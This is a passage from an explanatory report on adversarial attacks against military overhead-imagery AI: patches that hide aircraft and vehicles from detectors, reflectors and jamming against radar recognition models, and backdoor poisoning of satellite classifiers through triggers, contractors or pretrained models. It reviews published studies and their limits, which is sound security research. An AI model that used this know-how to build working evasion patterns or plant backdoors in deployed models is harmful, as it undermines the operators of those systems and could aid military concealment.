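*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in more difficult conditions by a team from RAND, a US research organisation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A drone followed a Jeep around a property in California's Mojave Desert, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), and recorded 22 video sequences. The sun caused glare, and the Jeep raised dust and sometimes drove behind trees.

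The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, another popular detector. One was trained only on ordinary photographs, and the researchers had retrained the other three on satellite, aircraft or drone images. They designed their patches to set off false detections inside the pattern and draw the detector away from real objects nearby, rather than to lower the score of the car underneath. Even if such a patch worked perfectly on a Jeep's roof, it would replace one detection with several false ones in the same place.

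The patches worked when added to images digitally. The researchers measured this by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds. For the version of the detector retrained on aircraft images, a large random pattern lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.27, and a computed pattern of the same size lowered it to zero.

The patches failed when printed on paper. The team fixed one measuring 4 by 4 feet (1.2 by 1.2 metres) to the roof of the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, but found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detectors did report false objects in close-up phone photographs of the same sheets, so the printing had probably not destroyed the patterns.

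The researchers suspected that scale was the main problem. The smaller pattern for the satellite model was 160 pixels wide, which is 48 metres on the ground at a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, but they had printed it at 1.2 metres, a fortieth of that width. When they shrank a pattern in an image file by just 10.5%, its effect disappeared. A camera looking 30 degrees off the vertical causes more distortion than that, foreshortening a pattern by 13%.

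Averaging over different sizes should make a pattern less sensitive to scale, but the team did this for only one patch, using sizes from half to double the original. They noticed no improvement, though this range is far short of a factor of 40. The detectors were also fairly weak, since the team had trained each for at most eight hours on a single graphics processor. Their model for satellite images scored 0.05, while the winner of the competition that used the same image collection scored 0.28.

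Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated", but they did not claim that no physical attack could work. Their experiment is strong evidence that a pattern computed from one set of images will not work at an arbitrary size in another setting. It is less informative about an opponent who prepares carefully. In the Adelaide experiment by Du and colleagues, the designers had pictures of the street and car park from the right height, and they printed the patterns at the size they had simulated. An opponent can often find out a commercial satellite's ground sample distance and photograph their own airbase from above, but getting hold of the detector would be much harder.

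### Distance, orientation and vehicle type

A pattern that worked on only one model of truck, seen from one side, would be of little use to an army. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, measured how well a single pattern works on other vehicles and at other distances. They used existing videos from cameras on the ground. In each video, one of nine military and civilian vehicles drives in a circle 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the camera, showing every side.

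In a white-box attack on YOLOv3, researchers laid a single faint pattern over every video frame rather than placing one on the vehicles. The pattern changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. One pattern, computed from infrared video of vehicles at 1.5 kilometres, lowered average precision by an average of 89% at the seven other distances tested. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by only 1%.

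In visible-light video, a pattern computed from two vehicles, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, lowered average precision for the other seven vehicles by a mean of 75%. The reduction ranged from 55% for a wheeled armoured personnel carrier to 96% for a pickup truck. An attacker who knows the detector therefore may not need a separate pattern for every vehicle and viewing direction.

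Van Lier and colleagues' overlay always covered the whole frame at full sharpness, even when the vehicle was far away and only a few pixels wide, whereas a patch on the vehicle would have shrunk with it. Their test therefore showed that an attack can work on targets of different sizes, but not that it still works when the pattern itself changes size. So the result does not necessarily conflict with the desert test, in which a 10% change in size was enough to defeat a patch. Shrestha and colleagues report that den Hollander and others had earlier found that patches for hiding vehicles became less effective as the camera moved away.

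### How many pixels the pattern gets

How many pixels a pattern covers depends on its size and the ground sample distance. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 15 by 6 pixels, and a one-metre patch on its roof covers about 3 by 3.

| Object | At 10 cm per pixel | At 30 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.5 by 1.8 m | 45 by 18 pixels | 15 by 6 pixels |
| Roof patch, 1 by 1 m | 10 by 10 pixels | about 3 by 3 pixels |
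| Strip on the ground, 20 cm wide | 2 pixels wide | less than 1 pixel wide |
| E-3 radar aircraft, about 47 m long | 470 pixels long | about 157 pixels long |
| Sheet, 10 by 10 m | 100 by 100 pixels | about 33 by 33 pixels |

With about ten pixels, a designer can choose little more than a few colours. The blur of the optics mixes those colours with the paint around them, and the mixture changes if the pixel grid shifts by half a pixel. The roof patch that worked in the Adelaide street was designed as an image of 200 by 160 pixels, but it would cover only about 4 by 3 pixels in a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres. The strips on the ground would be narrower than a pixel and would merge with the asphalt. Small patches on cars are therefore a plausible threat to detection from drones and low-flying aircraft, but probably not from a satellite at this resolution. An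 owner could still cover the whole car with a tarpaulin.

Large aircraft leave much more room. Take again the simple model with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, in which an aircraft scored 0.5. A patch can change its pixels drastically, say by half the brightness range. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a one-metre patch covers about 11 pixels and can lower the score by:

11 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

A six-metre patch covers 20 by 20 pixels and can lower it by:

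400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.0

The small patch barely changes the score, while the large one could lower it four times as much as the attacker needs. A real detector is much more complicated, but size should have a similar effect. A six-metre sheet fits on the wings of a transport aircraft or on the tarmac beside a fighter.

### Patterns on and beside aircraft

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested aircraft patches against ten detectors. They trained the detectors on one public collection of overhead images and computed the patches on another. They scaled each patch to the size of the aircraft, and placed some patches on the aircraft and others beside it. Placing a patch beside the aircraft is more practical, because a ground crew can unroll it without touching the aircraft and doesn't have to remove the patch before take-off.

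The table shows the average precision remaining after the attack, where 100% represents the detector's results on unaltered images. The columns for computed patches show white-box attacks.

| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | Computed patch on aircraft | Computed patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
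| YOLOv5, largest version | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The patches almost disabled YOLOv2, which was already old at the time, but most of the newer models held up better. The smallest version of YOLOv5 kept 84% of its score when the patch was on the aircraft, but only 39% when the patch was beside it. An object's surroundings can affect a detector because the detector uses them as evidence, much as a person expects to find aircraft on tarmac. The study gives no result for random noise beside the aircraft, so it doesn't show how much any unfamiliar square on the tarmac would have reduced the scores.

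An attacker without access to the detector would need these patches to work on models other than the one they were computed on. In one case, a patch computed on Faster R-CNN and placed beside the aircraft reduced Swin Transformer to 57.7%, about the same as a patch computed on Swin Transformer itself. But when a patch computed on Swin Transformer was placed on the aircraft, the five versions of YOLOv5 kept between 84% and 86% of their scores.

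Even the white-box results may not be good enough for an air force. If a base has 20 aircraft and the detector still finds half of them, an analyst will probably open the image and see the rest, along with the patches. Patches are more useful for hiding a single aircraft at an airfield that looks otherwise empty, because one missed detection may be enough to keep an analyst from opening the image.

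Most of this work was done on digital images, but Lian and colleagues also photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs into overhead images. They then tested patches on scale models of aircraft from several angles and distances. The detector often missed its targets in these tests. However, tests on scale models don't reproduce haze or the optics of a satellite, and Lian and colleagues didn't test patches on a full-size aircraft.

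### Tests on newer models

Most of these detectors are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones. Newer digital tests cover more recent models, but few use overhead images.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covers an entire vehicle with a pattern in CARLA, a driving simulator. This gives the attack many more pixels to change than a patch on the roof would. The study computed its patterns on YOLOv3 and also tested them on other detectors, including two that use transformers. The camera viewed the car from every side and from up to 60 degrees above the horizon. Satellites often view the ground from steeper angles, and from directly overhead the pattern on the doors would be invisible.

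*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests patterns made of simple shapes in a few chosen colours, which resemble ordinary military camouflage, against the object detectors YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. The tests were digital and included patterns on people's clothing. The study explicitly does not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in the real world.

The decals of Shrestha and colleagues come closest to the overhead case. The researchers simulated a camera looking almost straight down at a vehicle with a decal on its roof. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones they could use, then designed decals within that range. They computed the decals using one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing rectangles around objects, and then tried them on other models.

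They compared each decal with a control of the same size, because any large object on a roof can confuse a model. Subtracting the control's success rate removed most of the decals' apparent effect on detectors, leaving an attack success rate of no more than 2.6% on any of the four. The decals worked better against some of the segmentation models. Earlier experiments without such a control may therefore have overstated the computed pattern's effect by including what a plain sheet would also have done.

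Finally, they printed the decals and tested them physically, and found no sign that the attack worked. The results count against a strong effect, but the test was too small to rule out a weak one. The results were compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. The models were also several years old, so it remains unclear how well a printed pattern would work against the best current detectors.

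### Looking for the patch instead

Bold patches have another weakness, which is that they look like nothing else on an airfield. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) asked whether a defender could simply train a second detector to find them. He took ten existing patches, five from each of two earlier studies, pasted them into satellite images of airfields and trained a detector on the results. He measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1:

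F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The patch detector scored 0.999 on a separate set of 1,029 images. A defender could run it alongside the aircraft detector and use the patches it finds to locate the aircraft they were meant to hide.

The detector got this nearly perfect score on ten patterns it had seen in training. Patches would also be rare in real images, so most of the alerts could be false even at a low false-alarm rate, as with mobile launchers.

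In a harder test, Van Etten computed 24 new patches for hiding cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, and made many of them partly transparent so that they would stand out less. On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. He then trained a new patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24, where it scored 0.68 on average. The patches were therefore usually easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

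Fourteen of the 24 patches were not in the patch detector's training set, but it still scored between 0.42 and 0.89 on 12 of them. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, which were black-and-white patterns that looked quite different from the ten in the training set. One of these two also reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest result for any of the 24 patches, so being hard to detect did not make it less effective.

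A patch detector works well on patterns similar to those it was trained on, so an opponent has good reason to develop a different style and keep it hidden until a war. A defender could train the detector on more examples, but Van Etten left open how many it would need.

Patterns can also imitate something ordinary. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier aerial patch that resembles rust, which an observer might mistake for weathering. In their own tests, limiting the decals to printable colours made them more effective against three of the six standard segmentation models, which suggests that a restricted palette doesn't always weaken an attack. But a patch that looks like rust to an analyst may still have a texture that a trained detector can recognise, and Van Etten's test did not include the rust patch.

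A patch doesn't always have to fool a person, since analysts rarely open image tiles without alerts. A defender can reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of those tiles. If they checked 1%, they would have a 1% chance of opening any particular tile with a hidden aircraft, so the check would be more useful for discovering a widespread pattern than for finding one aircraft in time.

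## Are radar and infrared sensors harder to fool?

A printed pattern that hides an aircraft from a camera has almost no effect on radar, which measures echoes, not colour. An opponent would have to change the echoes with metal reflectors, absorbing materials or a transmitter. In simulations, a few well-placed reflectors make AI models mislabel most vehicles in radar data, but no one has published a test of this on a real radar system. Infrared sensors measure heat, so fooling them also requires different methods.

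### How a radar image forms

A satellite with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. With a pulse of bandwidth B, the radar can tell two objects apart if their distances from the satellite differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. For a bandwidth of 591 megahertz, that is about 25 centimetres.

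Separating objects along the flight path is harder. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna 3 metres long, the beam is about 6 kilometres wide at the ground 600 kilometres away. The satellite therefore records echoes from many positions as it moves. For each point on the ground, a computer aligns those echoes and adds them, so that echoes from that point reinforce each other and echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. The resulting image is as sharp as one from a far longer antenna.

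Each pixel in the resulting image records the strength of an echo and its phase, a measure of its precise timing. Developers can discard the phase and keep a greyscale picture, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains.

These microwaves are about 60,000 times as long as visible light waves, and they pass through a thin coat of ordinary paint to the metal underneath, so a red wing and a blue wing return nearly the same echo. *SAR-PATT* (2024) notes that changing the pattern on an object can't change the pixels of a SAR image. An attacker has to change physical properties such as the surface's roughness or how strongly it scatters microwaves.

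### What can change the echoes

The cheapest tool is a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that bounces off all three plates returns the way it came. For square plates with sides of length a and a wavelength λ, the peak radar cross-section is:

σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

A corner reflector made of 30-centimetre plates has a radar cross-section of roughly 310 square metres at a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres. A metal sphere would have to be 20 metres across to return as strong an echo. But each reflector works over only about a quarter of the compass, so an attacker needs at least four to cover every direction.

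Absorbing materials darken part of the target. Some researchers have proposed metasurfaces, panels that alter their reflections electronically, but *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes that technology as still developing. A transmitter can also add its own signal to the echoes.

Reflectors show up in real satellite images, though not everywhere. *SARLink* (2024), a study of communication by radar satellite, looked for corner reflectors placed on the ground in images from Europe's Sentinel-1. One with plates about 60 centimetres wide stood out on a dry lake bed but not on a grassy hill. Sentinel-1's pixels cover many metres of ground, so the reflector had to outshine much more grass than it would in a sharper image. The study didn't involve a recognition model.

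### Attacks on vehicle recognition

Most of the research uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Two US military research organisations, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, produced it in the 1990s.

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Peng, Peng and colleagues added the simulated echoes of small objects, called scatterers, to 1,000 of these images, all of which eight neural networks had labelled correctly. They computed the best position and shape of the scatterers separately for each image and network. One scatterer changed the label 53.7% of the time on average, two did so 77.1% of the time and three 87.2%. When tested on networks other than the one they were computed for, three scatterers changed the label only 25.7% of the time.

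Some of these scatterers were in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real reflector would return almost nothing because the vehicle blocks the pulses. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore kept all scatterers on the vehicle, so they could also move with it. Under that restriction, the team's method beat the earlier one in simulated attacks on nine classifiers. The team included researchers from the US Army's research laboratory.

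Both attacks also assumed a known viewing direction, an assumption Lemeire and colleagues dropped. They simulated 30-centimetre corner reflectors on and near each vehicle and used a computer to search for an arrangement that would work from every direction in the MSTAR images. The table shows how often the reflectors changed a correct label given by AConvNet, a network designed for radar images.

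| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| Three, computed positions | None | 40.7% |
| Four, computed positions | None | 69.1% |
| Eight, computed positions | None | 82.2% |
| One, computed position | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, computed position | Exact | 99.2% |

The random arrangement is a useful control that many tests of optical patches lacked, and it shows that bright spots alone explain little of the effect. The 99.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tested each position only on the image they had computed it for.

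An attacker could often know the angle, since satellite orbits are predictable, but would have to re-aim the reflector for each pass. There may be many passes. The Finnish company ICEYE alone was operating 48 radar satellites by June 2025.

The results also depend on how bright the reflectors are. MSTAR's images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues assumed a reflector seen head-on would be half as bright as the brightest point of a typical vehicle. They did not model echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle, or cases where the vehicle blocks the reflector. They also assumed the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications.

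According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. *SAR-PATT* reports an average success rate of up to 97.87% "in the physical world", but the test used RaySAR, a program that simulates radar images. The attack altered the surface properties of computer models of a car, a jeep and a van.

A foreign military would probably have neither the target model nor the radar images used to train it. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) comes closer to that situation by studying attacks that use synthetic images to mislead models trained on measured ones. Attacks using three scatterers succeeded 26.25% of the time, and an improved method raised this to 35.25%. Transfer attacks can also fool newer types of network. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports an average success rate of 68.82% against vision transformers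 that classify radar images.

### How far the MSTAR results apply

MSTAR is an easy test for a classifier. Each image has one vehicle near the centre, and all the images of a given type show the same physical scene from different angles. In the usual split, the 2,747 training images and the 2,425 test images differ by only two degrees in the radar's angle above the ground. Networks routinely label more than 96% of the test images correctly, but they may do so partly by recognising the ground around the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) maps the areas that most influenced one network's answers, and these areas lay more in the background than on the vehicle.

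A reflector beside a vehicle may therefore work because it disturbs a familiar patch of ground. A military model trained on many landscapes might resist it better, but it may also have to distinguish hundreds of vehicle types, which leaves more room for mistakes. The published rates don't show which effect would be larger. Lemeire and colleagues also simulated a radar about 5 kilometres from its target, as on an aircraft rather than in orbit.

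The success rates count any wrong label. If a classifier mistook a T-72 tank for a T-62, that would count as a success, but an analyst would still learn that there was a tank. MSTAR also tests only the labelling step, after someone has found the vehicle. In open country, bright reflectors might help a detector find a vehicle it would otherwise miss.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that does target a detector, using computed patterns that darken parts of ships in radar images. When the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, the patterns lowered its average precision from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image.

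Zhang and colleagues edited image files, but they suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect. To darken a ship in the image, the jammer's signal would have to reach the satellite out of phase with the ship's echo, so that the two partly cancelled. At a wavelength of 6 centimetres, an error of 3 centimetres in the length of the signal's path would brighten the ship instead. Such an error would be difficult to avoid on a ship that rolls with the waves.

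### The interference over Crimea

Cruder interference with radar satellites does happen. Universe Magazine's *Strange electromagnetic interference was detected over Crimea* (2023) describes bright strips in Sentinel-1 images of Russian-occupied Crimea from 23 and 24 November 2023. The strips formed a rectangle several tens of kilometres across near Sevastopol, and similar marks appeared near Yevpatoria. According to Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?*, the strips hid the ground beneath them.

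A transmitter on the ground has a large advantage over a satellite's radar. The radar's pulse has to travel down and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the transmitter's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. A fairly modest transmitter can therefore drown out the echoes if it uses the radar's frequency, which is 5.405 gigahertz for Sentinel-1.

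It isn't clear that anyone was trying to blind the satellite. Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* treats the strips as jamming, while the experts cited by Universe Magazine thought they came from a Russian radar, which may have been operating normally. Ordinary radars can leave similar marks. Covert Shores' *OSINT Radar Affecting SAR Satellite Images* shows interference over the Barents Sea in 2020, and Janes describes a processed Sentinel-1 image that shows the Swedish Navy's coastal radars.

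Whatever the motive, this was interference with the sensor, not an attack that exploited a weakness in a model. The strips would have hidden a ship equally well from an analyst working without software. They would still degrade a model's input, so a detector could miss a ship under a strip or mistake part of the strip for a ship. But an analyst can see that something is wrong, order another image and look for the transmitter. The jamming that Zhang and colleagues have in mind would be harder to notice, because its signal would be designed around the detector's weaknesses and leave the image looking normal.

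### Infrared and hyperspectral sensors

An infrared sensor records heat radiation, which depends on an object's temperature and on how readily its surface gives off heat. Insulation, heaters and metal foil can change this radiation, while a printed pattern does little unless its colours warm up differently in the sun. Edited images can still fool the models that analyse the sensor's output, as the TNO test with infrared video showed.

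Infrared satellites are also the main hope for tracking hypersonic glide vehicles, weapons that a rocket carries to the edge of space and that then glide towards their target at more than five times the speed of sound. The vehicles' surfaces can reach several thousand degrees, but from geostationary orbit they look only about a tenth as bright as the usual targets, according to the review *Detecting and Tracking Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Law, Gliponeo and colleagues, 2023). They may fill no more than 0.1% of an image, or about 65 pixels in a 256-by-256 image.

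Researchers have proposed neural networks to find such faint spots. One network in the review detected 99.2% of the targets in one public dataset and 95.6% in another, but neither dataset appears to contain a fast-moving target. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform against a real glide vehicle, even without an attack. A vehicle that covers so few pixels has little room for a computed pattern, so corrupting the training data may be more practical. Law and colleagues call backdoors an underexplored threat in this field.

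Hyperspectral sensors measure light in many narrow bands, often a hundred or more, so each pixel has a spectrum that can distinguish green paint from leaves. This makes a physical attack harder, because a disguise has to match the real material at many wavelengths. But the extra bands may make a digital attack easier. In the simple model used earlier to explain pixel-level attacks, 200 bands would give the attacker 200 times as many values to change as a single band would, making the advantage of a coordinated change over random noise about 14 times as large. Researchers were working on defenses by 2021, when Xu, Du and Zhang published a paper on protecting hyperspectral classifiers against adversarial attacks (cited in He, 2026, *The emerging AI battlespace*).

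### Could one object fool two sensors?

If a camera and a radar have different weaknesses, using both should make an attack harder. To hide an aircraft from both, an opponent might use a large cover with a computed colour pattern on top and reflectors or absorbing material underneath. This is physically possible. Microwaves pass through thin, dry fabric, so the colours would barely affect the radar and the designer could work on the two layers separately. The cover would still have to mislead two models the opponent has not seen, from two viewing angles, and wind could move the reflectors out of position. Adding a third layer to mislead an infrared sensor would complicate the design, because the sensor would detect the cover's own temperature.

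Lemeire and colleagues say nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR. If they are right, nobody has demonstrated a cover that misleads both a camera model and a SAR model. One object might still mislead both a camera and an infrared sensor, since both respond to its outer surface.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a cover hides an aircraft from the camera's model 70% of the time and from the radar's model 25% of the time, and that the two failures are independent. If either model can raise an alert, the aircraft stays hidden only when both fail:

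0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%

If the software requires both models to agree, the aircraft stays hidden whenever at least one fails:

1 − (0.30 × 0.75) = 77.5%

Under the stricter rule, the aircraft is harder to find than with the camera alone. A military worried about false alarms might still choose that rule because it filters out decoys that mislead only one sensor. Other systems feed both images into a single model. If that model relies mostly on one image, an attacker may need to alter only that image.

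The camera is also useless at night or under cloud, so an opponent who can wait for bad weather before moving an aircraft needs to mislead only the radar.

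## Can training data and image feeds be corrupted?

A pattern that fools one detector may fail against another, and an attacker rarely knows which detector the other side uses. Corrupting the training data can avoid this problem, because the model learns to respond to a pattern the attacker has already chosen. Researchers have planted such backdoors in models that classify satellite images by altering 10% to 30% of the training images. An attacker can also feed fake images to a model that hasn't been tampered with. Fake satellite images spread widely on social media during the 2026 Iran war, but getting one into a military's image feed is much harder than fooling the public.

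### How a backdoor works

Suppose a contractor labels 10,000 pictures of airfields for an aircraft detector. In 9,900 of them, the labels are correct. In the other 100, a dishonest employee pastes a small orange square beside each aircraft and deletes the rectangles that mark the aircraft. The developer, who knows nothing about this, trains the detector on all 10,000. Training looks for the weights θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

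minimise Σ J(x, y, θ) over the correct examples + Σ J(T(x), y′, θ) over the altered ones

Here T(x) is a picture with the trigger added, and y′ is its false label. With the weights that best fit both the ordinary and the altered pictures, the detector finds aircraft in ordinary pictures but misses those beside an orange square.

The simple model used earlier shows why a test on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal this. It gave an aircraft a score of 0.5, or a confidence of 62%. Suppose training also gives the model a unit that outputs 1 if the picture contains an orange square and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −5. The unit adds nothing to the score for an ordinary picture, so the confidence stays at 62%. Adding the square lowers the score to 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 and the confidence to 1%.

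A poisoned detector scores as well as a clean one if none of the developer's test pictures contains an orange square, however many pictures she uses. Months later, the opponent lays orange sheets beside its aircraft, and the detector misses the aircraft.

A cruder kind of poisoning needs no trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabels a few recordings of trucks as cars so that the model will mistake trucks in general for cars. A test that reports accuracy for each category would expose this, but a single overall accuracy figure might not. If trucks make up 3% of the test recordings, a model that gets every truck wrong loses only three percentage points of overall accuracy.

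### Experiments on satellite images

Brewer, Lin and Runfola published the first backdoor experiment on satellite images in 2022. According to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), they pasted a 25-by-25-pixel white square into the corner of some training images, gave those images false labels, and trained VGG-16, an older image classifier, on the mix of altered and unaltered images. They did this with two datasets, one showing types of land use and the other showing roads of different quality.

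The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending heavily on which categories the attacker wanted the model to confuse. Features common in satellite images also affected the result. A white square may be a poor trigger in images full of white roofs, because it is a less reliable sign of the false label there.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, repeated the white-square attack and compared it with a trigger that is much harder to see. They made this trigger by blending ten pictures from different categories. A wavelet transform separates a picture's broad areas of light and dark from its fine detail, and they used one to mix the blend into the broad areas only, at a strength of 40%. The edges of buildings and roads stayed sharp, and the picture's overall appearance changed slightly.

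In every case, the researchers altered 30% of the training pictures and relabeled each altered picture as the next category on the list, so "airplane" might become "baseball diamond". The table shows the results for two common classifiers on two image collections, UC Merced and AID.

| Classifier and collection | Trigger | Accuracy of a clean model | Accuracy of the poisoned model on ordinary pictures | Wrong labels when the trigger is present |
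|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, UC Merced | White square | 95.7% | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-18, UC Merced | Blended picture | 95.7% | 92.2% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-18, AID | White square | 94.7% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18, AID | Blended picture | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet-121, UC Merced | White square | 98.0% | 84.5% | 45.4% |
| DenseNet-121, UC Merced | Blended picture | 98.0% | 94.1% | 66.6% |
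| DenseNet-121, AID | White square | 94.9% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121, AID | Blended picture | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The white square lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on UC Merced, which a buyer might well notice, but by less than two points on AID. The size of the collections probably explains much of the difference. The researchers trained on 1,050 pictures from UC Merced, so they altered about 15 per category, compared with about 50 per category in AID. The model had to learn a different false label for each category, and 15 examples may have been too few.

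The success rates also favor the attacker, because Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. A clean model mislabels about 5% of ordinary pictures, and would probably mislabel more if someone blended another picture into them. The study doesn't compare the poisoned models with a clean model on the same altered pictures, so it is unclear how many errors the backdoor caused.

In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models on EuroSAT, a collection of about 27,000 pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite. They pasted a bright square into 10% of the training pictures and labelled all of those "river". The poisoned models then labelled every test picture containing the square "river". A square of two by two pixels was enough. On pictures without the square, one of the poisoned networks was 91% to 93% accurate, compared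 with 93% for a clean version. The attack was probably easier than the one by Dräger and colleagues because the model had to learn only one false answer.

### From a test file to an airfield

A square 25 pixels wide in the UC Merced pictures would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin. But in the experiments the square always appeared in the same corner, whereas a real tarpaulin could end up anywhere in an image tile. A model that had learned to respond to a square in one corner might ignore it elsewhere.

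The trigger used by Islam and colleagues would be even harder to build. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so even the smallest square, at two pixels wide, would measure 20 metres across. The square was also at full brightness in all 13 of the satellite's bands. One of those bands is at a wavelength of 1,375 nanometres, where water vapour in the air blocks nearly all light from the ground, so no sheet on the ground could reproduce the trigger. The blended trigger covers the whole picture, so an attacker would have to edit the image file each time they used it.

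In 2022, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* still listed physical backdoors as an open question for satellite imagery. It also noted that most of the research covered models that label a whole picture or every pixel in it, rather than detectors. Physical triggers are possible in principle. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) concluded that its methods could produce them, though it focused mainly on systems that verify a person's identity.

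### How much data an attacker must alter

Altering 10% or 30% of a collection is realistic only for someone who controls it, because false labels are easy to spot. Suppose a developer checks 20 training pictures at random. If 30% have false labels, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9%

If 10% of the labels are false, the developer still has an 88% chance of seeing one, but at 1% the chance falls to 18%. She also has to recognise that the label is false. That is easy if a motorway is labelled as a river, but few people could tell two similar tanks apart from above.

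Some evidence suggests that much smaller alterations can work. The 2017 study reported success rates above 90% after adding a small number of altered examples. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment with language models by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. About 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared, and larger models did not require more. If the same holds for images, collecting more data would not weaken the attack. But the experiment didn't involve images, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn.

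An attacker may also be able to corrupt training data without using false labels. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, lists "clean-label" attacks among the threats to US surveillance and targeting systems. In these attacks, the pictures are subtly altered but correctly labelled, so a person who compares the pictures with their labels finds nothing wrong.

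### Where an opponent could get in

Experiments have shown how altered data can affect a model, but the researchers altered their own copies of the data. They did not have to get it past a military's security, so their results provide little evidence about how hard that would be.

An attack through a hired training company comes closest to having been fully demonstrated. Islam and colleagues assumed that a small company or a local government agency pays someone else to train its model, and checks the finished model only on its own test pictures. The attacker then controls all the training data, so nobody else sees the false labels. A military contractor with vetted staff would be a harder target than a company on the open market.

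Developers may also train on public collections of labelled images. An opponent could publish a poisoned collection or alter an existing one, then wait for someone to train on it. None of the satellite studies tried to slip altered images into a collection that other people used. An opponent would have more direct access through a labelling contractor. *Poisoned Acoustics* names a compromised contractor and a malicious insider as possible attackers but only simulates their tampering.

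A pretrained model could carry a backdoor into a military's own system even if all the military's pictures were clean. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg warned of this in 2017, in the work that introduced backdoor attacks. The backdoor can survive because retraining only the last layers leaves the rest of the public model in place. For the same reason, the patterns that Bai and colleagues computed disrupted satellite models built on a public model.

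More thorough retraining may remove a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a defender could greatly weaken backdoors by further training the model on trusted, clean data, without knowing how the attacker had planted them. Islam and colleagues tried a related method on their satellite models, removing little-used units before the extra training, but the backdoor survived at every trigger size.

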